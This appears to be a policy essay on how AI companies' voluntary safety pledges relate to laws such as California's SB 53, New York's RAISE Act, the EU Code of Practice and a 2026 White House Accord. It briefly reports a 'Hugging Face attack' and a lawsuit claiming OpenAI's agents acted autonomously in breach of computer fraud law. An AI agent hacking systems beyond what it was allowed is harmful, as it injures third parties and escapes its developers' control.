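OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That summer they opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

OpenAI argued in an August letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models, and that the bill could drive engineers and businesses out of California. Wiener replied that he was only asking the large laboratories to do what they had already promised. Much of the bill did only that, but the companies hadn't promised to accept lawsuits or fines.

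Anthropic was more favourable. After Wiener amended the bill, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it targeted the largest models rather than the riskiest uses.

Opposing a bill doesn't break a safety pledge, and a company can sincerely think a bill is badly drafted. But OpenAI's preference for federal rules is less convincing because it hasn't consistently asked for strict ones. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license powerful models. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would exempt companies from state AI laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. The March proposal is close to the bargain in Maxwell's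 model, because companies would have accepted voluntary arrangements to avoid binding ones.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it that month.

The AI industry is also divided in its political spending. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Brockman was spending his own money, so his views may not be OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, less than two weeks before it dropped its pause pledge.

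In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it appeared the day after Trump's order on voluntary vetting, in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress had also just drafted a federal AI bill.

The Future of Life Institute concluded the following month that public messaging from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' positions on legislation. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it may judge opposition to a bill more harshly than others would. Support for a law doesn't prove good faith, because a company that already pays for safety tests may want its rivals to pay too, or a company may want a single federal law to replace many state ones.

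### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 pledges, were not among the signatories. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to:

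1. Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the auditor's reports.

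The Accord contains no penalties, and the four undertakings don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or hold back a model if the controls fail. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The signatories agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

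The timing fits the theory of regulatory threat. The Hugging Face attack had strengthened calls for regulation, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill shares many of the Accord's principles.

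But the threat of regulation didn't come from Trump, who still opposed federal legislation, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive". If the Accord was a way to avoid regulation, the companies were trying to avoid regulation by Congress and the states, with the president's help. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing they would ever do.

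The Cato Institute sees the Accord as a flexible way to regulate a fast-changing technology. Companies can choose an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one. After an accident, the audit records could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or had followed the best practice of the time.

The Accord could also gain legal force without a new statute through routes other than the FTC. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that customers may write the Accord's terms into contracts, and that courts and insurers may treat them as the normal standard of care. These routes could affect even companies that never signed, but only if customers, courts or insurers choose to use the Accord.

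That may be too slow if a dangerous new laboratory refuses to join. The Cato Institute raises this problem and adds that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories had already complained in August about the secrecy of the government's earlier voluntary framework.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race can reduce the risks, according to Duball. The experiments on voluntary programmes suggest that hiring an auditor under the Accord could make a law less likely, especially since the leading American laboratories all signed. A signatory could reply that an auditor hired this year is better than a law that may never pass. Whether the Accord replaces a law or becomes the basis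 for one depends largely on whether Congress keeps working on the FRONTIER Act.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which is investigating some of the signatories. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October.

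The task force's leaders met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for the Accord's four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor. By 31 December, the companies must form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. CNA reports that they also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

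An outsider who confirms that a company hired an auditor on time still won't know what the auditor found. It is unclear whether the outside evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI will count as auditors.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law also bars them from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and protects employees who report serious dangers.

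New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

In Europe, a company that follows the Code of Practice to show it complies with the AI Act must also write a safety framework.

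| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| What the company must publish | Its framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Who checks | The state emergency office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces the law | The EU's AI Office, which receives the full documents |
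| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must tell the AI Office and still meet the AI Act's requirements |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring safety audits, which Crowell & Moring call its distinctive feature. In October 2026, California passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. Audits could help because a state attorney general can't easily tell whether a company's staff are following its framework.

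The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, based on its reported revenue. If a new model would raise that revenue by 1%, delaying the model by a week would cost the company about $8.5 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that loss, although a public finding that the company broke the law might do more damage. The maximum European fine, based on the same nine months' revenue, would be almost $1 billion.

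A company can also avoid a penalty in California by changing its framework before breaking it. It then has 30 days to publish the new version. The law is looser here than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required advance notice of changes.

The law also may not cover everything a company has promised. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the pause pledge from that policy.

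A company can't escape EU rules as easily by weakening its framework, because it must still reduce its models' risks to the standard set by the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the nearest thing to a pause pledge backed by law, although the companies write the criteria for what is acceptable. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but Meta must still comply with the Act.

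### Fuller frameworks, weaker pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The first four had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. This is close to the comparison suggested earlier, because the laws required frameworks but mostly not pauses.

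Companies' safety frameworks became fuller while their pause pledges weakened, which is some evidence that legal duties affect the conduct they cover. But a company can write a longer document cheaply, while a pause could cost it billions, so the pause pledges might have weakened first even without a coming law. The fuller frameworks weren't necessarily stricter either. The institute found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

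The laws may have encouraged companies to promise less. If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to replace "will" with "may" wherever the law allows. This probably doesn't fully explain why companies weakened their pledges, since Anthropic began loosening its promises in 2024, before SB 53 existed. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum standards that companies can't rewrite, as the AI Act does in general terms.

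### Enforcement so far

The first serious accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having "High" hacking ability. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's missing White House pledges, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

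OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, Fortune reported. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general could ask a court to decide who was right, which would not have been possible if the same words had been only a voluntary pledge. But if a framework is unclear, the company that wrote it may benefit from the ambiguity.

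The Hugging Face attack has led to a class action against OpenAI in California. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking a state computer fraud law, and cite SB 53 to argue that it can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense. The plaintiffs can't seek SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney general can.

By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have fined an AI company for breaking its own safety framework. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models had taken effect only four months earlier.
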